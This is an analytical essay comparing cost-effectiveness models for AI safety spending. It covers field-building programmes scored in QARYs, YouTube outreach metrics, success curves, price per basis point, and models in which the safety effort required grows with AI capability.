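The Center for AI Safety analysed four student programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three events for people already working in machine learning, all held at NeurIPS, a large conference. The Center compared both groups with directly funding a talented scientist to study trojans for a year.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
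|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (high-school students) | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
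| Funding a scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The model assumes that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic with ten times the baseline relevance. Multiplying these factors gives 100 QARYs for one year of work, which adjustments for discounting and productivity reduce to 84.

Atlas scores badly mainly because it costs so much per student. Its students are also the youngest, so the adjustments for productivity, leaving the field and the time discount reduce its score the most, by a factor of about 70, compared with about 50 for undergraduate stipends and 14 for the professional events. The model leaves out Atlas's aims beyond technical safety research, and the modellers hadn't been able to check the inputs for Atlas with its organisers.

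### Half a research year for fifteen dollars

The social comes out nearly nine times as cost-effective as the workshop. We can work back from the modellers' intermediate totals to see why:

300 attendees × 2.2 × 0.052 × 4.3 years = about 150 QARYs

The average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists because many were professors. The modellers assumed that the relevance of each attendee's research rises by 0.052, and that 4.3 years of career remain after discounting. Multiplying these three numbers gives about half a QARY per attendee, at a cost of roughly $15. The modellers counted as an attendee anyone they estimated had stayed for more than five minutes.

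A commenter who checked the code found half a QARY per attendee surprising. The modellers estimated the rise in relevance by asking people who knew the events what they thought participants had worked on before and afterwards. The modellers say this isn't a robust way to estimate such an important input, and recommend comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. The social would still be as cost-effective as funding the scientist if its effect were 170 times smaller, but the evidence doesn't rule out an effect of zero.

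The social also can't use much money. The model reflects this by having the number of participants grow more slowly than the budget, and the modellers conclude that a funder with a lot to spend should pay for several kinds of event.

### Where assumptions about difficulty remain

Ranking the programmes doesn't require a value for D. If each QARY lowers the risk by the same small amount, that amount multiplies every programme's score equally, so two funders whose estimates of alignment's difficulty differ by a factor of 100 can still agree on which programme is best.

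Readers may disagree about the relevance weights. The modellers also scored a hypothetical prize for research on power aversion, which aims to make AI systems avoid seeking power. They consider this research ten times as relevant as research on trojans. The prize would cost $50,000 and add 490 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), compared with 26 for the real prize on trojans. The modellers accept that a programme's impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance. Someone who thinks alignment is mostly ordinary engineering would probably give adversarial robustness a higher relative weight than someone who thinks it needs new ideas.

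The weights on researcher types involve a similar judgement. Counting a professor as a hundred engineers makes sense if the field mainly lacks people who set research directions. If a professor counted the same as a scientist, the social's score would fall by more than half.

The 20% time discount depends on how the field will grow. The modellers argue that early researchers have an outsized influence on a small field. If work on understanding the internals of AI models had begun a year earlier, they suggest, the subfield might now have 20% more people. They consider even a 30% discount plausible, and say that an earlier arrival of advanced AI would also raise the rate. A 20% chance each year that AI arrives and makes further research useless would justify the whole discount by itself, but would imply a median arrival date only about three years away.

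Other people think the most useful safety research needs more advanced AI systems to study. If research became 20% more valuable each year, a year of research done eight years from now would be worth 4.3 years of research today, instead of a sixth of a year. When the discount rate is low enough, undergraduate stipends become more cost-effective than all the professional events.

A smooth discount also represents a deadline poorly, because it still assigns some value to research that comes too late. A student who entered their third year in 2023 would finish a PhD in about 2031, which is later than many forecasters now expect AGI.

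Finally, adding up research years treats them as interchangeable. The 300 small shifts at the social count the same as about 16 similar people moving full-time from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness. If progress on alignment depends on a few people spending years on one difficult idea, the 16 full-time researchers are worth much more than the 300 small shifts. The modellers list threshold effects among their omissions.

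### Converting research years into basis points

The modellers say that someone could link QARYs to basis points of risk, or set a fixed exchange rate between them. With logarithmic returns, the link has the same form as Cotton-Barratt and Dewey's career calculator:

risk reduction per QARY = (risk × share of it that doubling the research removes) / (0.69 × total QARYs by the time AI arrives)

The total must also be in QARYs, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose 1,000 researchers work for four years before AI arrives. The total is 4,000 QARYs if each is an average scientist working on adversarial robustness, but about 400,000 if each resembles the talented scientist in the comparison, which makes every programme look a hundred times less cost-effective.

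Using the larger total and a 10% risk, we get these prices per basis point:

| Programme | Doubling removes 10% of the risk | Doubling removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety workshop | $0.84 million | $8.4 million |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $7.1 million | $71 million |
| Undergraduate stipends | $8.2 million | $82 million |
| Funding a scientist | $16 million | $160 million |
| Student group | $20 million | $200 million |
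| Summer course | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Atlas Fellowship | $590 million | $5.9 billion |

The order is the same in both columns, but the funding decision may differ. Linchuan Zhang would comfortably fund a robust project at $100 million per basis point. A funder with that limit would support the student group in the first column and reject it in the second. QARYs can therefore help a funder divide a fixed budget between programmes, but deciding how large that budget should be still requires a view about the difficulty of alignment.

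These prices also reflect the size of the field twice, first in the programmes' QARYs, which are discounted partly because the field will be larger later, and again in the formula. A proper link would use undiscounted research for each year, exclude research done after AI arrives, and treat any influence on other researchers separately.

A fixed exchange rate would be simpler but, like a fixed price per basis point, would be accurate only for small programmes. The workshop adds 360 QARYs, less than a thousandth of the assumed total. If a funder could spend $100 million at the workshop's cost per QARY, the spending would add 330,000 QARYs, and a fixed rate would overstate the benefit by 37%.

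The measure would still be incomplete with either kind of link, because QARYs exclude the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. A programme that trained people for government would therefore score zero, however much it lowered the risk.

### Counting new researchers

Other evaluators have stopped at research output and made fewer adjustments. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* uses a survey and participants' later careers to estimate how many people the camp brought into the field. It finds that 5–10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. For comparison, Arb Research uses a grants database to estimate that a year's training for one person costs $53,000.

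If each new researcher went on to produce 10 QARYs after discounting, the camp would add about 330 to 830 QARYs per $1 million, which is at least close to the score for undergraduate stipends. But even a full career of average research on adversarial robustness comes to only 4.5 QARYs, so reaching 10 would require recruits who are better than average or work on more relevant topics.

### Minutes of YouTube viewing

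The output that Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, measure is even further from a change in risk. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

An audience of average people scores 1, and a more influential audience scores higher. Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important message compared with those of Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. The message factor runs from −1 to 1 depending on how much the evaluator agrees with the video, so a video can do harm in this model.

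Abramovitch and Austin find that good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Promoting existing videos with YouTube adverts would buy about 8 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. These are average returns, and they acknowledge that marginal returns would be more useful to a funder.

Some of the data was wrong. The estimate put Miles's costs at $1 million, a figure meant to include unpaid time, but he replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. The estimate also left out his videos for another channel, which raise his viewing time about 4.5-fold. With both changes, his work is roughly 15 times as cost-effective as the estimate implied. Mistakes like these are a reason to measure output, because the people involved can spot them within days, whereas nobody can look up a grant's true effect on existential risk.

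It is harder to settle whether minutes are the right thing to count. Dickens argued in the comments that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and a TikTok account came first with 217, six times as many as the next best. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less.

Viewers' responses also vary a lot between videos. One video about emailing politicians led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Another, made with the group behind the same emailing tool, had 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails.

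80,000 Hours (2025) uses a similar measure for its videos, without the quality adjustments. Including staff time, its first two long videos cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of engagement, or about 9 and 2.6 hours per dollar.

To compare videos with training programmes, a funder would need to know how much viewing produces one new researcher. At 200 adjusted minutes per dollar, a channel would match AI Safety Camp if it produced one for every 40,000 to 100,000 adjusted hours. A few people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety partly because of Miles's videos, but these reports are too little evidence to estimate a rate.

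## How much the choice of formula changes the result

The models above differ in their formulas, their inputs and sometimes what they measure, so we can't tell from their published results which of these causes a disagreement. One way to find out is to give the formulas the same inputs. None of the modellers has done this, so the calculations below are new except where they repeat a published figure.

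### One point, several curves

Dickens's 12% chance of success at about $5.25 billion of total spending can serve as the common point. A straight line from zero through that point rises by 12 / 5.25, or 2.3 percentage points per billion dollars. For an exponential curve like Jones's, but without a floor on the risk, we need:

1 − exp(−k × 5.25) = 0.12, which gives k = 0.0243

The slope at that point is k × 0.88, or 2.1 points per billion. The other curves in the table pass through the same point.

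| Curve | Marginal return at $5.25 billion (points per $1 billion) | Chance of success at $52.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.3 | 120% |
| Exponential | 2.1 | 72% |
| Exponential that levels off at 50% | 2.0 | 47% |
| Log-normal, 68% within a factor of ten of the median | 1.7 | 43% |
| Dickens's distribution | 1.4 | 36% |
| Log-uniform, starting at $1 billion | 1.4 | 29% |
| Logistic, steepness 0.02 per $1 billion | 0.2 | 26% |
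| Logistic, steepness 0.1 | 1.1 | 94% |
| Logistic, steepness 0.5 | 5.3 | 100% |

Excluding the logistic curves, the marginal returns are within a factor of 1.7 of each other, so the choice of curve makes little difference when estimating the effect of an extra few million dollars. It matters much more for a tenfold increase in total spending, where the estimated chance of success ranges from 29% to 72%, except on the straight line, which gives an impossible 120%.

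Jones's formula includes a floor for risk that is impossible to remove. Setting the floor at half the risk hardly changes the marginal return at $5.25 billion, but it lowers the chance of success at $52.5 billion from 72% to 47%.

A single point doesn't determine a logistic curve. The slope where the chance is 12% equals the steepness parameter × 0.12 × 0.88, and that parameter can take any positive value. The log-uniform curve has the same problem to a lesser degree. If it starts at $100 million instead of $1 billion and still passes through the same point, its marginal return there falls from 1.4 to 0.6 percentage points per billion dollars.

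The logistic curves also start above zero. With a steepness of 0.1, the chance of success is 7% even if nobody spends anything. None of these three curves is Cook and Corlouer's, because they apply their logistic curve to preparedness, not dollars, but their discounted probability of success also stays above zero when there is little money. It is 0.031 with a starting capital of $4 million, a thousandth of the default.

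### The same range, two distributions

Dickens's range for D runs from $1 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose two people accept that range and have no further opinion about where D lies. One gives every doubling the same probability and the other gives every dollar the same probability. At $5.25 billion, their chances of success are:

log-uniform: ln(5.25) / ln(1,000) = 24%

uniform in dollars: (5.25 − 1) / (1,000 − 1) = 0.4%

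| Total spending | Log-uniform: chance | Log-uniform: points per $1 billion | Uniform: chance | Uniform: points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.25 billion | 24% | 2.8 | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| $50 billion | 57% | 0.29 | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| $100 billion | 67% | 0.14 | 9.9% | 0.1 |
| $500 billion | 90% | 0.03 | 50% | 0.1 |

At the lowest level of spending, the chances differ by a factor of 56 and the marginal returns by a factor of 28. Above about $145 billion, the uniform distribution gives the higher marginal return.

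Giving every dollar the same probability puts 90% of the probability above $100 billion. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* sets a test for ignorance that allows at most 30% in any tenfold range, so this distribution fails. The log-uniform version narrowly fails too, with 33% in every tenfold range. Dickens has up to 50% in a tenfold range, because he puts three quarters of the probability in the upper half of the whole range. This also lowers his chance of success from 24% to 12%.

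The same thing happens less visibly in Jones's simulations, where spending one year's GDP removes a share of the removable risk drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.99. Although this range includes almost every possible share, it implies considerable confidence about cost. In 81% of draws, the share is between 0.1 and 0.9, which means that removing half of the removable risk costs between 0.3 and 6.6 years of GDP. That cost range spans a factor of 22, whereas Dickens's range for D spans a factor of 1,000.

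As in Cotton-Barratt's formula, the result depends on the width of the range as well as the distribution within it. If total spending is $5.25 billion, the next billion dollars adds 2.5 percentage points with Dickens's range, 3.8 with a range of $3.2 billion to $316 billion, and 1.5 with a range of $100 million to $10 trillion.

A point estimate is the extreme case, because someone who is sure that D is $6 billion will think the next billion raises the chance of success from 0% to 100%. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) worries that this leads people working on AI to overestimate their chance of making the difference, and recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which a small contribution to the odds still justifies the work. Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can also make work look too unpromising. With a point estimate of $32 billion, the next billion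 seems to achieve nothing, but with Dickens's range it raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to back-of-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, lists both point estimates of difficulty and non-logarithmic returns as complications.

### When logarithmic returns are a reasonable choice

Choosing logarithmic returns limits how much difficulty can matter. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of effort, the same chance that the log-uniform distribution from $1 billion to $1 trillion gives. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are at least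 that tractable. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare. So most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

Kwa's argument has exceptions. One is clearing rubbish from a backyard, which has roughly constant returns because each dollar removes the same amount. Another is teleportation, which nobody works on because nobody has a plan for achieving it and the laws of physics may forbid it. One commenter applied the teleportation exception to alignment, citing MIRI, which saw no promising approach to the core problem.

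Another commenter called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", which we should abandon once we know something about the problem. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have vaccinated billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. A modeller who knows something similar about alignment, for instance that any solution must involve very expensive experiments on frontier models, should prefer an S-shaped curve.

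### Averaging the cost or averaging what a dollar buys

Even with a fixed distribution for D, a modeller can summarise it in two ways that give very different answers. In billions of dollars, the log-uniform distribution gives:

average of D = (1,000 − 1) / ln(1,000) = 145

average of 1/D = (1/1 − 1/1,000) / ln(1,000) = 0.145

Dividing 1 by the average cost gives an estimate that an extra billion covers 0.69% of the problem. Averaging 1/D, where D is the cost, gives an estimate of 14.5%, which is 21 times as much. With Dickens's own distribution, the second estimate is 16 times the first.

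A commenter on *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* gives an example of the same effect. One charity buys bednets for $1 each. Another will pay either $0.50 or $1.50 per net, with equal probability. A $100 donation buys 100 nets from the first charity and either 200 or 67 from the second, an average of 133, so the second is better. But if a donor promises to pay for exactly 100 nets, the second charity's nets will cost either $50 or $150, an average of $100, and the two charities are equally good. The right average therefore depends on whether the donor fixes the amount of money or the number of nets.

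*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* at first recommended dividing the average cost by the average effect, but its author later agreed with commenters that donors usually give a fixed sum. In one example, saving a life costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990 with equal probability. The average cost is $1,000, but a fixed donation of $6,000 to a programme that can repeat the intervention saves an average of one life per $30 or so.

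The gap between the two methods grows quickly with uncertainty about the cost. If the cost follows a log-normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, the methods differ by a factor of exp(σ²). This factor is 3.3 if we are 68% confident of the cost to within a factor of three either way, and 200 if we are 68% confident to within a factor of ten.

For alignment, averaging 1/D is right if the work is divisible, so that doing a tenth of it brings a tenth of the benefit. Dividing by the average of D is right for a society that has promised to pay for a solution whatever it costs and wants to know its overall return per dollar. A donor who adds to other people's spending on an all-or-nothing problem instead needs the marginal return, which at $5.25 billion is 2.8 points per billion. The average of 1/D, which amounts to Dickens's proportional credit, is about five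 times too high for that donor.

Multiplying two separate averages can be just as misleading. In an example from finm, a coin flip decides whether a box contains a puzzle that pays $1,000 but is almost impossible, or one that pays $1 and is very easy. An attempt is worth less than $1, but multiplying the average reward (about $500) by the average chance of success (about one half) gives $250. Models that treat the risk from AI and the difficulty of alignment as independent can make the same mistake.

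### The implied price of a basis point

Most of the models imply a price for reducing the risk by a basis point. For Jones's baseline, the first dollars reduce the risk at this rate:

ln(2) × 0.5 × 1% = 0.35 percentage points per year's GDP, or 35 basis points

At a GDP of $31 trillion, that is about $890 billion per basis point. The mix-up between one year and ten in Jones's model concerns the value of a life, not the effect of spending, so it doesn't affect this figure. Dickens's curve rises by 1.38 percentage points (138 basis points) per billion dollars, so a basis point costs about $7.3 million, assuming that failure to solve alignment always leads to catastrophe.

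The last column of the table gives the price of removing one percent of whatever risk the model starts with.

| Model | Price per basis point | Starting risk | Price of removing 1% of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, first dollar | $890 billion | 1% | $890 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | $40 billion | 1.85% | $74 billion |
| Rethink Priorities, megaproject | $6.4 billion | – | – |
| Cotton-Barratt and Dewey, example | $70 million | 10% | $700 million |
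| Denkenberger and colleagues | $58 million | 5.4% | $310 million |
| Dickens | $7.3 million | 88% | $640 million |
| Cook and Corlouer | $2.7 million | about 68% | $180 million |

Once we allow for the size of the risk, the last four models agree to within a factor of four, although they use different curves. Without that adjustment, they differ by a factor of 26. The agreement is only weak evidence that any of them is right. The inputs are all largely guesses, those in the Cotton-Barratt and Dewey example are invented, and Denkenberger and colleagues asked the same question about doubling. Cook and Corlouer's starting risk is also approximate, because their probability of success is discounted. Shulman and Thornley's price is for a package that consists mostly of pandemic measures, so it is weak evidence about AI.

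Jones's price is about 120,000 times Dickens's. We can break up this gap by changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumptions | Price per basis point | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | $890 billion | – |
| Removable risk is 100% instead of 0.5% | $4.5 billion | 200 times cheaper |
| The exponential curve passes through 12% at $5.25 billion | $4.7 million | 960 times cheaper |
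| Dickens's distribution replaces the exponential curve | $7.3 million | 1.6 times more expensive |

The size of the removable risk accounts for a factor of 200 in the gap. Nearly all the rest comes from the assumed cost of removing that risk. In the third row, the spending needed for even odds falls from $31 trillion, or one year's GDP, to $28 billion. The shape of the curve matters very little here and slightly narrows the gap, so Jones and Dickens would still disagree enormously if they used the same formula.

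### Which results depend on the formula

Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI depends mainly on its formula. His direct-effect model makes early work 3.3 times as valuable as late work because, with logarithmic returns, extra work is worth more on the problem that will get less attention. If both success curves were straight lines with the same slope, the amount of other work would not matter. The same estimates would then give a ratio of 0.22 × 1.5, or 0.33, making late work about three times as valuable as early work.

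Dickens's comparison with work for animals also depends mainly on the formula. His headline ratio of 1.7 is proportional to the chance of solving alignment, so with the same range for D it would be about 3.4 under a log-uniform distribution and 0.06 under a uniform one. His decision to give every dollar proportional credit matters a great deal too. Because the ratio is so close to one, a moderate change in the field-building multiplier can also change which option looks better for animals.

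Jones's recommended budget depends mainly on parameter values. In the published version of the model, which uses an exponential curve, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP. Suppose we replace that curve but still assume that spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. The best budget rises to 20% with a straight line, which is enough to remove all the removable risk in ten years, and falls to about 7.5% with a log-uniform threshold between about 0.03 and 32 years of GDP. These are large differences in money, but cutting the effectiveness of spending to less than a third of its baseline reduces the budget to zero. With the units corrected, the best budget is zero for the straight line and the exponential, and just under 1% of GDP for the log-uniform threshold, where the spending barely pays for itself.

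Approximating a curve can change the result more than choosing a different curve. Jones derives a simplified formula for the best budget, which is the value of removing all the removable risk minus a correction for how well spending works. At the baseline, the formula gives 60% − 20% = 40% of GDP, two and a half times the exact answer. Jones notes that the approximation fails when spending is this large. With half the risk, the formula gives 10%, close to the exact 8.3%.

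The spending rates that Cook and Corlouer recommend depend mainly on parameter values, especially the date when AGI arrives, which can change the rate severalfold even when the curve stays the same. The formula matters more for how a funder should respond to difficulty or to a small budget, because an S-shaped curve makes it worth saving money to reach the steep part. This reason for waiting would disappear if the curve were steepest at the start.

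Rethink Priorities' 2023 model and Shulman and Thornley's calculation have no success curve, so their results for catastrophic risk depend on how large a reduction someone enters.

The success curve and the value of D do not affect the Center for AI Safety's ranking of training programmes, as long as the programmes are small. The relevance weights do affect the ranking.

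## What changes if required effort grows with AI capability

In all the curves compared so far, D is a fixed amount of work. But a more capable AI system may be harder to make safe, because it can more easily escape control. If so, D rises while people are still trying to reach it.

None of the cost-effectiveness models has an input for how required effort grows with AI capability. Cotton-Barratt lets early and late AI differ in difficulty, but each difficulty is fixed. Jones holds the effectiveness of spending constant, and Rethink Priorities and Shulman and Thornley have no difficulty parameter, D, to vary. Cook and Corlouer come closest. They say their 3% yearly depreciation of research can represent work going out of date as AI advances, but their model holds constant the preparedness needed for even odds. They list treating research and capabilities as independent as a limitation, though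 they expected it to have little effect.

A fixed D is reasonable if it describes the AI that exists at the deadline and everyone agrees how capable that AI will be. It causes problems when a decision affects how capable the AI is, or when a modeller compares AI systems that differ in capability.

### A formula for a growing requirement

The simplest way to add the link is a power law:

D = D0 × (C / C0)^γ

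C is the capability of the AI that has to be safe, and D0 is the effort required at some reference capability C0. If γ is 0, the required effort D is the same at every capability. If γ is 1, doubling capability doubles the required effort, and if γ is 2, it quadruples it. None of the modellers uses this formula, so the calculations based on it below are new.

Let G be (C / C0)^γ, the factor by which the required effort has grown. Total spending z is enough if it reaches G × D0, so growth in capability has the same effect on the chance of success as dividing total spending by G. This is true for any curve that relates total spending to the chance of success, and it lets us compare slowing AI down with funding safety. If total spending is $50 billion, preventing one doubling of capability raises the chance of success as much as another $21 billion would if γ is 0.5, another $50 billion if γ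 is 1, and another $150 billion if γ is 2.

Growth in capability can raise or lower the marginal return on spending. It shifts the distribution of D to the right on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape, and the marginal return is the height of that distribution at spending z, divided by z. The return therefore falls if spending is below the distribution's peak and rises if spending is above it.

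A log-uniform distribution has no peak. If its limits at the reference capability are x and y, and w is ln y − ln x as before, then:

chance of success = ln(z / (G × x)) / w

marginal return = 1 / (z × w)

The chance falls as G grows, but the marginal return doesn't change until G × x exceeds z, when both drop to zero.

On Jones's exponential curve, αN becomes αN / G when required effort grows by a factor of G. A small increase in required effort lowers the marginal return if αN × x is below 1 and raises it if the product is above 1, where x is now the share of income spent. At the published baseline budget, the product is 6.93 × 0.158, or about 1.1, close to the value at which the marginal return peaks. Doubling the required effort from this baseline lowers the marginal return by only 14%.

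The next table shows what happens when capability grows tenfold and total spending is $50 billion. The log-uniform range is $1 billion to $1 trillion at the reference capability. The exponential curve starts from the same chance of success and has no floor on the risk.

| γ | Growth in required effort | Log-uniform: chance | Log-uniform: points per $1 billion | Exponential: chance | Exponential: points per $1 billion |
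|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 57% | 0.29 | 57% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 40% | 0.29 | 23% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10 times | 23% | 0.29 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 100 times | 0% | 0 | 0.8% | 0.02 |

With $500 billion of spending, the exponential curve initially gives an almost 100% chance of success, and another billion adds only 0.0004 percentage points. If γ is 1, tenfold growth in capability lowers the chance to 57% and makes the next billion about 180 times as valuable.

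A logistic curve behaves similarly, with the turning point near even odds. Take the earlier example in which Cook and Corlouer's funder spends $600 million a year for eight years, and suppose that growth in capability raises the required preparedness by half over that time:

| Difficulty | Chance, fixed requirement | Chance, requirement up by half | Points from the next unit, fixed | Points from the next unit, up by half |
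|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 41% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 31% | 14% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 8% | 5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Depreciation captures only part of the effect of a rising requirement, because each new unit of research also covers a smaller share of what is needed.

A fixed price per basis point cannot account for G. This causes no error if the true curve is log-uniform, because the price stays the same. If the curve is exponential, the price in the first table rises almost fivefold when γ is 1, and a funder using the old figure would overpay.

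Uncertainty about γ only modestly reduces the benefit of additional spending. If γ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the log-uniform curve gives a 24% chance of success, but the next billion still adds 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.29 for a fixed requirement.

In the published version of Jones's model, the best budget falls to zero once the required effort has grown 4.2-fold. But more capable AI may also be more dangerous if nobody works on safety. If that risk rises in proportion to capability and γ is 1, the increase in risk cancels out the increase in required effort. If γ is below 1, the case for spending something on safety gets stronger as AI improves.

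### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth and risk

Economists who study growth have published models with a link of this kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this formula:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume, and x is the share of that maximum it consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, including any output lost by banning risky technologies. α determines how fast the risk rises with technology, and β determines how much it falls when society gives up consumption.

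They assume β is greater than α. Otherwise society could not lower the risk without eventually giving up all consumption, which they regard as destroying civilisation by other means. They also assume β is above 1, so safety spending has diminishing returns. They consider this reasonable partly because of Shulman and Thornley's cost-effectiveness estimates.

In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so keeping the risk constant means consuming a share of output proportional to 1/√A. If society consumes everything at a technology level of 1, then at level 4 it can consume half of its potential output of 4, and the other 2 units go to safety. At level 16, it can consume 4 units, and 12 go to safety. Between levels 4 and 16, the output that goes to safety grows sixfold while technology grows fourfold, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.3. With further improvement, γ falls towards 1.

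Trammell and Aschenbrenner are fairly optimistic. As society grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it becomes willing to spend a growing share of its output on safety. Under the best policy, existential risk rises at first, while society spends nothing on safety, and later falls as spending grows. In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points because it shortens the dangerous period.

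This optimism depends on the benefit of extra consumption falling quickly enough as people get richer. In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper, catastrophe may also be impossible to avert if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

The result is also hard to apply to AI safety grants. In this model, society spends on safety every year forever, whereas D is a total that people need to reach only once. The model also has a planner who raises spending as the danger grows, but a donor can't assume that governments will do this. In addition, A covers all technology and grows at 2% a year. According to its abstract, a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), still finds that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive.

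The power law is only one option. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner instead model the risk as either rising with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of risk, or levelling off below a maximum. With either formula, growth adds much less risk than under a power law.

### Safety knowledge that a more capable model needs

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies a similar idea to AI alone. A regulator limits the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per month, which rises with capability. Safety knowledge lowers the hazard, as in Gan's other model, so an AI system needs at least this much of it to stay within the limit:

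knowledge required = ln(hazard of the system without any protection / permitted hazard)

In Gan's scenario, development runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first AI is safe enough without further safety knowledge. The last has 57 times the permitted hazard, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. Gan's formulas imply that a system halfway along the capability scale needs only two halvings, and that development at full speed covers the second half of the scale in three months.

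One halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the whole requirement takes at least 17.2 months. Gan's solution is to pause development for a year of safety research, then follow the original schedule a year late. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the schedule then requires an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Below 57%, no plan can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

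Safety research can also speed up AI development, a possibility Gan includes in a companion paper. If 1% more safety spending raises capability by e% in the formula for D, the marginal return on the log-uniform curve is multiplied by 1 − γ × e. When e is 0.5, extra spending does not change the chance of success if γ is 2, and lowers it if γ is higher.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom models safety as something that improves with time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. The risk of catastrophe from launching after t years is:

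risk at launch = p0 × e^(−r × t)

The risk today is p0, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In the simplest version, the yearly death rate is 1 in 40 before a successful launch (m0) and 1 in 1,400 afterwards (m1). The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a world that starts with a 50% risk should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 19%. If it removes 50% a year, the world should wait about four years and launch at a risk of 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that the world should launch at once.

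Bostrom's formula doesn't include spending, and its risk never rises with capability. We can represent a growing safety requirement by lowering r, the annual rate at which safety work reduces risk. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, but the system awaiting launch also becomes more capable and this adds 5% a year, the best wait is still about nine years, but the risk at launch rises from 19% to 30%. If growth in capability adds risk as fast as safety work removes it, there is no reason to wait.

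In a fuller version of the model, the rate of safety progress changes once AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" then, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with the work. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slower. In this version, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Most of the cost-effectiveness models only count research done before AGI arrives, so they leave out any done during such a pause. Bostrom also warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, leading to a riskier jump in capability when it ends.

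### AI systems that do safety research

If AI systems can do safety research, a dollar buys more of it as capability grows. We can represent this by multiplying the research each dollar buys by (C / C0)^λ. If all the spending happened at the final level of capability, only the difference between γ and λ would matter, and the two effects would cancel if γ and λ were equal.

But AI doesn't increase the research that earlier spending bought. Suppose γ and λ are both 1, capability grows tenfold, and people spend half of the $50 billion before the growth and half after it. The late half buys as much research as $250 billion would have bought earlier, so the total is equivalent to $275 billion of early spending. The requirement also grows tenfold, so the chance of success on the log-uniform curve is 48%. Without help from AI, it would be 23%, or 57% if the requirement also stayed fixed. An extra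 billion adds 0.53 percentage points if spent late but only 0.05 if spent early. This supports MacAskill and Davidson's advice to save money for the intelligence explosion, provided there is enough time to spend it then.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the most striking evidence that λ is above zero, an experiment from April 2026. The task was to train a strong AI model with a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Two researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the performance that the strong model loses by having a weak teacher. Nine copies of Claude then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. At the $500,000 a year that the Center for AI Safety's models assume for a talented scientist, the two researchers' work would have cost roughly $20,000 to $30,000, so the copies of Claude recovered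 about four times as much for a similar sum.

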